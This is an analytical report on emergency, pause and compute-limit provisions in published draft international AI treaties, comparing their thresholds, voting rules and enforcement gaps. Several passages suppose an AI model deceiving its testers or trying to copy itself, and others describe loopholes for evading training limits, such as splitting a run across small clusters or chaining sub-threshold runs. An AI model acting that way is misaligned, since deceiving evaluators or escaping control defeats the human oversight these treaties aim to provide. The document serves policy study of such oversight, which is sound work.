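# Emergency and halt provisions in published draft international AI treaties

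## The draft treaties and the kinds of halt they contain

Since 2023, researchers and advocacy groups have published draft agreements that would let states, or an international body acting for them, stop the training of dangerous artificial intelligence. Most of the drafters worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Companies are trying to build it, but the drafters think nobody yet knows how to control it, so they propose holding back its development until somebody does.

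In these proposals, a halt is any stop to AI training or to the use of AI chips. Some halts take effect automatically under a rule in the text, and others require an order from a named body. The drafts differ considerably over who could give such an order and on what grounds. Some drafts have numbered articles that diplomats could already start editing, while others are lists of recommendations that may cover the power to stop a training run in a single line.

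### Where governments stand

No state has adopted any of these texts. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a binding treaty on AI, but its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe it as the first of its kind. The plan that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* depends on the United States and China, but they judged that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

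In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The magazine Reason reported in November 2026 that the bill, which has not been enacted, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It would be a national law, and Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

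### Nine proposals

Nine proposals appeared between 2023 and November 2025, four of them written as treaties. The earliest is the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which Tolga Bilge published in 2023. According to Scholefield and colleagues, it would set up an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission and a Joint AI Safety Laboratory. Only the laboratory could conduct training runs above a certain size, and runs above a much larger size would be banned for everyone.

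*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti 2023) is modeled on Bilge's treaty, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Usually called the compute cap treaty, it has fourteen articles and the formal title Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. Scholefield and colleagues credit it to Miotti and Akash Wasil, though the current version carries only Miotti's name. Article VI commits states only to negotiate in good faith to create an international agency, and until those talks succeeded each government would have to enforce the ban within its own borders.

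The other two treaty texts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long argued that superintelligence could kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the first of the two, appeared in September 2025 alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters say at the outset that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. The treaty would establish an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all member states, an Executive Council of 15 states that makes the main decisions, and a Technical Secretariat of expert staff under a Director-General.

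Scher and colleagues, who work in MIRI's Technical Governance Team, published the second text in November 2025. Much of the wording is the same as in the first, but the governing bodies differ. They drop the conference of all members, start the Executive Council with just two states, the United States and China, and turn the expert staff into the Coalition Technical Body. They say they chose this structure partly because it reflects who matters in AI and partly for speed, since an agreement is easier to change when few parties have to consent. Much the same people probably wrote both texts. Aaron Scher had already presented a treaty proposal from the team in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, before the book came out.

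The remaining five proposals have no treaty articles. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single, highly secure international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI, and a moratorium for everyone else. The moratorium is central to their plan, but they say they do not address its political feasibility or the legal rules that would enforce it.

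*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, takes a more gradual route. It outlines a framework convention, a broad treaty that settles aims and procedures first and leaves the demanding obligations to later protocols, as the UN climate convention does. The first protocol would cover AI safety and sort systems into four tiers of risk. Systems in the third tier could exist only in a joint international laboratory, and nobody could develop those in the fourth until adequate safeguards existed. The protocol would also provide for a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set and monitor standards, and an adjudicator for disputes.

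The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants a treaty that every UN member signs, and an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. Developers would need the agency's approval before starting large training runs or releasing models. The proposal is a list of policies about two pages long. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a policy plan by Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport of the campaign group ControlAI, also relies on the amount of computation in a training run. Scholefield and colleagues report that the plan uses this measure rather than a model's parameter count because it is easier to monitor.

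Scholefield and colleagues themselves recommend a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The group behind the proposal had already made it in Time in 2024, a year before the paper, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*. The treaty would rely mainly on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have already set up to test advanced models. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, states would have to make sure that its development paused. The paper's summary gives the institutes the authority to pause development, but its recommendations leave that to states.

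| Proposal | Authors and date | Form | Main institution or mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation | Bilge, 2023 | Treaty text | International commission and joint laboratory |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Hausenloy and colleagues, October 2023 | Proposal without articles | One laboratory with a monopoly, moratorium elsewhere |
| Compute cap treaty | Miotti, November 2023 | Treaty text | Enforcement by states, duty to negotiate an agency |
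| Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges | Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024 | Outline of a convention and a protocol | Council, commission, agency, laboratory, adjudicator |
| A Narrow Path | Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and Newport, 2024 | Policy plan | Training computation as the measure for limits |
| PauseAI proposal | PauseAI, version of October 2024 | Policy list | Agency similar to the IAEA |
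| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Scholefield and colleagues, March 2025 | Recommendations | Network of AI safety institutes |
| September 2025 MIRI draft | MIRI, published with *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Treaty text with commentary | International Superintelligence Agency, council of 15 |
| November 2025 MIRI draft | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Treaty text with commentary | Coalition with a US-Chinese council and a technical body |

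Several of the nine drafts come from the same people or organization. Miotti contributed to three, Bilge to two, and MIRI produced two more. Agreement between drafts on a number or a mechanism is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if nine separate groups had reached the same answer.

### Why the drafts act on training

The drafters mostly think it is too late for governments to step in when a company releases a model or somebody misuses it. Scher and colleagues argue that if a system exists that can do catastrophic harm simply by running, governments must control every place where it runs, which takes far more invasive measures than monitoring training. Training a model also usually takes many times more computing power than running it, as Cass-Beggs and colleagues point out, so whoever has trained one capable system can run a great many instances of it. And once a developer has published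 a model's parameters, nobody can take them back. Hausenloy and colleagues compare this to biological weapons, which states regulate without waiting for someone to engineer them first.

Training is also easier to detect than most other parts of AI development. An algorithm can be sent by email, but a large training run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which few companies make. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", which are roughly the properties an inspector would want. Cloud companies already record how much computing power each customer uses for routine business reasons.

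Scher and colleagues say they would prefer a treaty that limits what a model can do rather than the computation used to train it. They limit computation because no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and ability tends to rise with computation. They also concede that this proxy is getting worse in one respect, because some recent models improve by using more computation on each answer, which a limit on training does not count.

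The drafts measure a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs. Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

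The total depends on each draft's definitions. Both MIRI drafts define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters. That covers the long initial phase, called pre-training, as well as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adjust an existing model. It excludes prompting, which changes no parameters. The total also depends on the number format, because computers can do the same calculation with longer or shorter numbers. The MIRI drafts count either the operations as performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever total is higher. Miotti's compute cap treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and gives no rule for converting other formats. Developers now do most of their training in shorter formats, so the treaty, read literally, would miss most of the arithmetic it exists to limit. Miotti is unlikely to have intended this, and one more sentence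 in Article I would fix it.

### Three kinds of halt

A standing limit is a ceiling in the treaty itself. Training above it is forbidden from the day the treaty takes effect, and no official has to find anything wrong with a particular model. Both MIRI drafts set the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, would therefore be illegal even if its purpose were harmless, unless the developer had obtained one of the exemptions those drafts allow.

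Some bans are less automatic because somebody would have to decide whether a given system qualified. The compute cap treaty sets a ceiling but also prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much computation they took. The proposal by Cass-Beggs and colleagues bans its fourth tier absolutely, but the ban applies only to systems that an expert assessment has placed in the tier.

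A pause order stops work that the treaty otherwise permits. For example, a training run of 10²³ FLOP is below the ceiling in the November 2025 MIRI draft, and inspectors might approve it. If monitoring during the run then found signs that the model was deceiving its testers, the Coalition Technical Body could order a pause, because the draft lets it act on "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause would last until the body thought it safe to continue. The order could also cover a whole class of runs, which would matter if the problem seemed to come from a training method that other developers were using.

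The Conditional AI Safety Treaty depends entirely on a decision of this sort. Crossing its computing threshold only triggers audits, and a developer could continue to any scale as long as the safety institutes remained satisfied. In PauseAI's proposal the main decision comes earlier, because its agency would approve or refuse a large run before it started. The closest provision in the compute cap treaty is Article IV, which requires each state to develop and regularly test a plan for halting dangerous AI development swiftly. Miotti's example is stopping a run just before or just after it crosses the ceiling. This would mostly enforce a standing limit, and it gives no international body the power to interrupt permitted work.

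An emergency change alters the limits themselves. Drafters want this power because a fixed limit on computation constrains AI abilities less as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the MIRI drafts require no oversight below 10²². Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced a roughly sevenfold saving on its own, according to the same line of research.

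Under either MIRI draft, the Director-General could lower the ceiling the day after someone published a saving of that size, if waiting would pose a security risk. The new ceiling would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. A company's planned run might therefore become illegal within a day, though nothing about the run had changed. The compute cap treaty has no such provision. Its member states would review the ceiling at a conference in Geneva at least once a year, which is slow if a discovery like the transformer arrives between conferences.

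### Majority, consensus and veto

A standing limit needs no further vote once states have accepted the treaty, but pause orders and emergency changes require a decision. The voting rule for that decision can matter as much as the power itself. On a full council of 15, eight members could act against the wishes of the other seven under a simple majority, while a two-thirds rule would require ten votes. The September 2025 MIRI draft uses a majority for most council decisions and two-thirds for a few, such as appointing or recalling the Director-General.

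Consensus and a veto both let a single member block the others, but they differ when members disagree and nobody gives in. Under consensus, the proposal fails and things stay as they were, whereas a veto applies to a decision that someone else has already taken, which stands until a member strikes it down.

Under the November 2025 MIRI draft, the Executive Council can take a new step only if the United States and China agree, but either country can veto a decision of the Coalition Technical Body. So if the technical body orders a pause, training stays stopped while the two governments argue, unless one of them vetoes the order. If the order had to come from the council, training would continue while they argued.

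## Training limits that apply without a vote

A standing limit needs no further agreement among governments once they have ratified it. If the United States and China joined the November 2025 MIRI draft and soon stopped agreeing on anything in the Executive Council, a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would still be illegal, because each state promises in Article IV not to conduct such a run or let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. Developers can tell in advance whether a run would exceed the limit, since the total depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run.

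Each government would still need a law that binds its companies to the limit, and a state that discovers a training run above the ceiling must report and stop it. The run can resume only if the Coalition Technical Body approves. Enforcers would not have to prove intent, because under the text by Scher and colleagues, states must assume that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence.

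### The numbers

| Proposal | Size of run (FLOP) | What happens above that size |
|---|---|---|
| Bilge's treaty | 10²³ | Only the joint laboratory may train |
| | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Nobody may train |
| Compute cap treaty | 10²¹ | States must regulate development and use |
| | 10²⁴ | States must ban development, possession and use |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | 10²⁴ | Only the consortium may train |
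| PauseAI proposal | 10²⁵ | Developers need an agency's approval |
| Both MIRI drafts | 10²² | Developers need approval in advance |
| | 10²³ (post-training) | Nobody may train without an exemption |
| | 10²⁴ | Nobody may train without an exemption |

The figures for Bilge's treaty, the consortium and PauseAI come from the review by Scholefield and colleagues, who take the consortium's limit from another 2023 paper by Miotti and Wasil. PauseAI's limit also depends on a model's parameter count and on whether its developers expect any of its abilities to exceed those of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. *A Narrow Path* would begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, according to *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a commentary on the plan.

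MIRI's ceiling is slightly below the compute developers were using to train near-frontier models in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. A training run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, so a small company could afford to break the rule.

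The compute cap treaty has the same ceiling but is much stricter about existing models. Under Miotti's Article II, states must prohibit the possession and use of any system above 10²⁴ FLOP, with no exception for older ones. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 such models as of mid-2025. Companies would have to withdraw them, and anyone who had downloaded one would have to delete it. The MIRI drafts let people keep using old models, because many are already public and nobody can recall them. The drafters think states can prevent large modifications, so further training of an old model may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

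The commentary in the November draft describes that last limit as a rule for models created before the agreement, but Article IV applies it to any post-training run. A developer who pre-trained a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP and then fine-tuned it with 2 × 10²³ FLOP would break the rule, even though the total is below the general ceiling. The text also does not specify whether successive runs on the same model count together. If they do not, someone could modify an old model without approval through a series of runs just under 10²² FLOP each.

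### Approval in advance

The compute cap treaty leaves training runs between its two limits to national regulators. Developers must show that they follow appropriate safeguards, such as information security rules and outside audits, but they do not need permission for individual runs.

The MIRI drafts require permission for training runs above 10²² FLOP. Before starting one, a state must send the agency the training code and an estimate of the computation, and give agency staff supervised access to the data. Under the September 2025 draft, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the run is approved if the agency has not responded after 30 days. The agency can extend this period repeatedly by giving notice, though states may appeal against excessive delays to the Director or the Executive Council. An agency that opposed a run could therefore keep delaying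 it without refusing it, so the 30-day rule mostly protects developers when the agency fails to respond because it is overwhelmed or has lost the file.

The November draft has no such deadline. Inspectors representing the United States and China must both be physically present at the training facility and approve in writing before training starts. Either can withhold approval or demand changes, and silence counts as a refusal. If either government recalled its inspectors, no new training run above 10²² FLOP could lawfully begin anywhere in the coalition unless it was exempt from needing the inspectors' approval. Under the September draft, the same runs would go ahead after a month if the agency were too divided to answer.

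This is a safer default if the main fear is superintelligence, but it puts third countries at a disadvantage. A Brazilian company that wanted to train a model with 2 × 10²² FLOP would need the consent of an American and a Chinese official, either of whom could hold it up for commercial reasons. Article IV specifies no grounds for refusal and provides no appeal. The November draft also protects confidentiality less, because its technical body passes information on declared runs to both governments, whereas the agency in the September draft may share such information only if it finds a violation. Inspectors are not allowed to remove data or storage devices, but they would still see how a competitor trains its models.

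Inspectors must also check that the developer uses only techniques on a list kept by the technical body. This would catch a run that was modest in size but used a new, much more efficient method.

The November draft is less clear about who else can refuse a training run. The technical body may deny a run if its staff do not get enough access to the data, which adds a third possible refusal. It may also grant certain activities "a presumption of approval", but the text does not specify whether that presumption binds the American and Chinese inspectors, and it would have little effect if it did not.

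### Chips and factories that stop by default

Two other provisions in the November draft stop work even when no one has broken a rule. Under Article VII, if the technical body concludes that it cannot adequately verify what AI chips are doing, their owners must power them off. Inspectors or another approved method are then used to confirm that the chips stay off.

Shutting off chips is a much blunter measure than limiting training, because the same chips also run existing AI services. For this reason, Barnett (2026) treats it as a last resort in *The Closing Window*. It might still be needed early. Scher and colleagues, including Barnett, think that current monitoring technology has security holes, and that chips would probably have to be either monitored continuously on site or shut off until the technology matures. A data centre that inspectors had not yet reached could therefore be shut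 off on the first day.

Article VI applies the same principle to manufacturing. Factories must halt production of AI chips if their output cannot be tracked and monitored, or is not yet, until the technical body declares that acceptable measures are in place. The agreement elsewhere gives states 120 days to register and consolidate their existing chips, but Article VI gives factories no grace period. Read literally, it would stop production everywhere until monitoring was in place. That would affect few sites, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips.

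Both stops require a judgment by the technical body, so neither is fully automatic. No vote is needed, but a United States veto could still keep some chips on by blocking a finding that they were unverifiable, or keep a factory closed by blocking a declaration that it was now properly monitored.

### What sixteen chips can do

The limits on training and the limit on unmonitored hardware are meant to work together. In the November draft, any cluster faster than sixteen H100 chips combined must be in a declared facility. Smaller clusters can stay outside declared facilities, so the drafters had to consider how much illegal training someone could do on one.

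An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and roughly twice as many 8-bit ones. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at half the chip's top speed, or about 990 trillion operations per second. At that rate, sixteen chips perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. They would take about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10²² FLOP and 730 days to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴. MIRI points out that a two-year run would be unprecedented and that somebody might notice it.

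The limit for modifying old models looks weaker by the same calculation. Sixteen chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days. That run would be illegal without approval, but the owner could attempt it on hardware that nobody has to monitor.

Ordinary users are unlikely to exceed the limits by accident. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so a home machine would have to run continuously for between one and three years to reach 10²² FLOP. The compute cap treaty's lower limit is 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 would reach in about twelve days if 8-bit operations counted.

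### How quickly the numbers go out of date

All of this assumes that a given amount of computation will keep producing the same ability. The drafters' figure, which dates from 2024 and is based on models from 2012 to 2023, is that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would match one of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today.

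Newer estimates are considerably higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and measures how fast the least computation used to reach each level of ability fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold drop per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The paper forecasts a drop of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2-fold and 200-fold.

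Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review of such estimates, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The review acknowledges that this figure is shaky, because few developers publish how much computation they use, benchmarks quickly stop being useful, and some of the trend lines are fitted to only a handful of models. In August 2026 Barnett still gave a range of 3 to 60. Epoch AI's figure is probably the best one to use for now, but it is too uncertain for a treaty to depend on.

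| Annual reduction in computation needed | Source | A 10²⁴ run in two years would match, today | Time until an ability that takes 10²⁴ today takes 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Epoch AI, low end | 4 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 years |
| 3× | The drafters' 2024 figure | 9 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 10²⁶ | 2 years |
| 20× | MIRI, expectation | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 years |
| 50× | Epoch AI, high end | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 years |

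The last column matters most for the MIRI drafts, because under them nobody oversees training below 10²² FLOP. By Epoch AI's best guess, a model that now takes two years to train on sixteen chips would take a week on the same chips two years from now, and its developer would not have to report the training to anyone.

The drafters respond that progress would not continue at this rate under the agreement. The November draft also bans research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient, and MIRI expects this to keep computation and ability more closely tied. The ban would help only once the agreement is in force, which MIRI imagined would happen one to two years after publication. By December 2026, a year had passed without a negotiation. If progress is tenfold a year, the ceiling would now have to be about 10²³ FLOP to be as strict as it was in November 2025. The compute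 cap treaty has the same written ceiling as the November draft but is two years older. Even at the slower rate of threefold a year, its ceiling would have to be roughly 27 times lower to be as strict as it was in November 2023.

There is also some evidence that a ceiling would itself slow progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 88% of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that save more computation the larger the run: the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. If this is right, much of the gain that looked like steady invention came from using a few old ideas in larger runs. A ceiling would not undo the savings already made, but it would stop developers from increasing them this way.

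The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the finding depends on extending the trend to 10²³. Epoch AI also observes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which fits better with the view that developers had found better data.

### The case against limiting computation

MIRI accepts many of the objections to limiting training by computation. Computation is only a rough measure of a model's ability, since a model trained on good data can outperform one trained with more computation on bad data. It is also unclear how much models gain from computation spent after pre-training, and researchers have not settled how to count every operation. MIRI still prefers a limit on computation to one on ability, because a developer can calculate the computation before training.

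The more serious problem is that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs. MIRI describes its ceiling as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to train superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement begins. The lower limit is a second gamble, that illicit research will not make 10²² FLOP enough either. MIRI argues that this uncertainty is a reason to set the limits low. This seems right, but negotiators would still not know how low to set them.

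A commenter on MIRI's post suggested that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough to train a dangerous model. One H100 could do that much computation in little more than a day. The commenter thought that a limit this low would be very hard to enforce, and that governments should plan so that they don't have to enforce it. Barnett accepts much of this, writing that limits on computation would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The limits are therefore useful only if training a dangerous model takes more computation than people can do on hardware that nobody can find. The drafters are counting on this, and each year of progress in algorithms makes it less likely to be true.

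Another commenter raised the opposite objection. The EU's AI Act treats models above 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one above 10²⁶. Both laws impose duties on developers but don't forbid training at those sizes, so a ban at 10²⁴ would strike many officials as extreme. The commenter suspected that legislators had chosen their numbers for political feasibility rather than safety. MIRI's side agreed, and hoped the post would be useful to current regulators because it focused on safety.

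Developers could also get around a training limit by spreading a run over many small clusters. A hundred clusters of sixteen H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if they worked together perfectly, and the chips would cost around $50 million. The November draft covers this in principle, because it counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are. Detecting such clusters is harder, and AI companies keep publishing better methods for training across distant sites. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but notes that a smaller permitted size would make tracking more intrusive and that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

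A training limit also does not cover the computation that models use to produce each answer. Barnett replies that dangerous amounts of it might be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. Inspectors would then have to check what models are doing as well as whether anyone is training one.

A ceiling on new training assumes that existing models are not already too dangerous to use. In late 2025 MIRI judged that the best of them were not yet that dangerous, and its drafts let people keep using them. Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes one that can substantially help to develop a more dangerous successor. If companies train such a model before a treaty takes effect, the ceiling would come too late, and governments would have to control how people use the model.

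### Who may exceed the limits

Bilge's treaty and the Multinational AGI Consortium both reserve large training runs for an international laboratory. Bilge's laboratory would also study how to make AI safe. *Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter, likewise combines training limits that fall over time with a joint safety laboratory modeled on CERN, the European physics centre.

The MIRI drafts exempt activities rather than an institution. They name safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples, and the Director-General can deem other activities safe. An exempt run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, and neither draft sets an upper bound. The September draft requires two-thirds of the Executive Council to approve an exemption. Under the November draft, the technical body grants the exemption and it stands unless a council member vetoes it, so it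 could stand even if most governments failed to notice it.

Neither the Conditional AI Safety Treaty nor Miotti's compute cap treaty exempts an international institute from its training limits. Under the compute cap treaty, however, states promise to negotiate an agency that would research highly powerful AI. The agency could lift the ceiling if it acquired compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The treaty does not specify whether the agency may train systems above the ceiling to obtain that evidence.

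One objection to exempting a laboratory from the ceiling is that an AI that escapes control is as dangerous if the laboratory built it as if a company did. The ceiling exists because nobody knows how to control what larger training runs might produce. The laboratory should therefore conduct larger runs only if the ceiling is low enough for them to be safe, in which case states will want to conduct them too.

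Supporters of a joint project reply that it would avoid a race. A laboratory with no competitors is free to stop when something looks wrong, and it can keep its models more secure than a dozen companies would. They also argue that researchers must work on powerful systems to learn how to control them. This reply answers the worry about haste better than the worry that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, whoever is in charge. Scher and colleagues reject the joint project, along with other alternatives, for that second reason. However, a globally monitored development project is one of the conditions they suggest for eventually lifting the restrictions, alongside a safety field with years of success. Bilge's upper limit is a compromise between these positions, since it lets the laboratory go further than everyone else, but only up to a point.

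## Orders to pause a training run

A limit on computation does not stop the training of a model that turns out to be dangerous below that limit, so someone has to notice the danger and stop the run. Few of the drafts give an international body that job, and those that do leave much of the procedure unspecified.

| Proposal | Who decides | Evidence | What stops | Who must stop it | Who lets it resume |
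|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 MIRI draft | The agency | "Worrisome" abilities or behaviour | One run or a class of runs | Not specified, presumably states | The agency |
| November 2025 MIRI draft | Coalition Technical Body | The same | The same | The same | Coalition Technical Body |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | AI safety institutes | Unacceptable risk | Development of a model | States | No rule |
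| Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges | Expert assessment | Unacceptable risk | Any system in the fourth tier | States | Nobody, until adequate safeguards exist |
| Compute cap treaty | Each state, at home | "Highly dangerous" AI | Development and use | Developers in that state | No rule |

### The power in the MIRI drafts

A single sentence in Article IV of each MIRI draft lets the agency pause training over "worrisome" abilities or behaviour. The agency can do this without asking the Executive Council first.

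The September draft, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, lets the International Superintelligence Agency order a pause to a training run but does not specify which part of the agency may do so. Other provisions in the same article do name a part. For example, the Technical Secretariat may change the limits, and two-thirds of the Executive Council must approve an exemption. The staff can therefore probably order a pause on their own, but a government that disliked an order could argue that it needed the council's approval. The November draft, by Scher and colleagues, avoids this ambiguity by giving the power to the Coalition Technical Body, though either member of that draft's council could veto its order.

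"Worrisome" is a low standard, and it is not one of the twenty terms that Article II of the November draft defines. The technical body doesn't have to show that a model is dangerous or that its developer has broken a rule. Behaviour counts as well as ability, so a fairly weak model that lied to its testers might be enough for a pause order. Read strictly, though, the draft requires the evidence to come from monitoring. If an employee reported that a model had tried to copy itself, inspectors might first have to request a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) and find something wrong with it themselves.

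The drafts also do not define a "class" of training runs. A class could be every run that uses a certain algorithm, or every run above 10²³ FLOP. An order to pause every run above 10²³ FLOP would in effect lower the ceiling. An explicit emergency change to the ceiling would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval, but a pause order has no expiry date. A technical body that expected to lose the council's vote could therefore order a pause instead. The drafters probably did not intend this, and they could prevent it by giving class-wide orders the same thirty-day limit.

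A class-wide order would probably not apply to runs below 10²² FLOP, which neither draft places under oversight, so if a new training method were dangerous even at 10²¹, the agency would have to lower the 10²² limit as well. It is less clear whether an order would apply to exempt runs above the ceiling. The September draft's monitoring rules cover runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and anything larger is subject only to unspecified "oversight". The November draft extends the same rules to every run above 10²², which is an improvement because an agency is most likely to need to interrupt the largest runs.

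Neither draft specifies who must carry out the order or by when. The order presumably binds the state where the run takes place, which would need a law that lets it stop a company's work. Permitted runs can be short. On the drafters' assumptions about chip speed, a thousand H100s would reach the ceiling in about twelve days and ten thousand in 28 hours. Inspectors who took a checkpoint halfway through the faster run would have 14 hours to test it and get the run stopped. An order against a single run might often come too late unless inspectors had made scheduled stops a condition of approval, which they could do under the November draft.

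A pause order issued late in a training run would achieve little, because it applies only to training. Article IV does not prohibit using the last checkpoint, so the developer could perhaps keep using a model that had alarmed the inspectors.

The agency alone decides when training resumes. Article IV provides no safety test for this decision, no timetable for reviewing it and no appeal. The September draft lets states appeal against slow approvals, but only before a run begins. Article XI of the November draft allows the Executive Council to arbitrate disputes. But the remedies MIRI lists in its summary of the article all follow a confirmed violation, and a developer whose run is paused may not have violated anything.

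The developer might not see the evidence behind a pause order. Article XIII lets the technical body test new models to adjust the limits, and keeps the details secret unless the Director-General thinks that releasing them would reduce the chance of human extinction. Secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of how a model became dangerous could help someone else build one. But if the body based a pause order on the same tests, the developer would have trouble fixing the problem without knowing those details.

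### Runs that a state discovers

Under the November draft, a state that discovers a training run above the limits must halt it even without an order from the agency, and this duty is not restricted to the state's own territory. It covers runs that a state finds through its "own verification efforts", and the draft commits the United States and China to using their intelligence services for verification, which would mean watching each other. If Chinese intelligence found an illegal run in Texas, Article IV would literally require China to halt it. The drafters presumably meant that China should report the run and the United States should halt it. They could fix the text by adding "within its jurisdiction".

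The provision is also unclear about which runs it covers. "The designated thresholds" could mean only the ceilings or could also include the 10²² FLOP threshold for reporting. Suppose a government finds that a company is secretly conducting a run of 5 × 10²² FLOP. Under the first reading, the company has broken the reporting rule, but this provision does not require the government to stop the run. The second reading is safer, but it needs an exception for runs the agency has already approved.

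Resuming an illegal run might be easier than getting permission for a legal one. Under the September draft, an exemption above 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval from two-thirds of the Executive Council, but resuming a discovered run needs only "approval from the ISIA" (the agency). Under the November draft, a new run needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, but the rule on resumption mentions neither. A sensible agency would apply the stricter procedure anyway, but a treaty should not give developers a reason to start a run before seeking permission.

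### The safety institutes' trigger

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, AI safety institutes would evaluate models during development, at intervals the institutes approve. Scholefield and colleagues do not specify whether one institute's finding of unacceptable risk is enough to trigger a pause, or how institutes would settle a disagreement.

The number of AI safety institutes needed to trigger a pause makes a large difference. Scholefield and colleagues count seven governments with such an institute or something similar: the UK, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Suppose each institute wrongly judges one safe model in twenty to be dangerous, misses one dangerous model in five, and makes its mistakes independently of the others. If any one institute could trigger a pause, the seven would stop about 30% of safe models. If all seven had to agree, they would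 stop only about 21% of dangerous ones. A majority of four would stop about 97% of dangerous models and almost no safe ones.

The institutes' mistakes would not be independent, which weakens the case for deciding by majority. Scholefield and colleagues report that an institute may be able to conduct the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own jurisdiction, and that the others would have to recognise its results. Six institutes would then be voting on a report by the seventh. At worst, each government would judge its own companies and have a strong incentive to be lenient. A majority vote would be worth little unless several institutes had deep access to the same model.

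Another difficulty is that the treaty would need China as a party, and as of March 2025 China had no official national institute. Researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work, but someone would have to decide which of them could make a finding and whether they had one vote or several.

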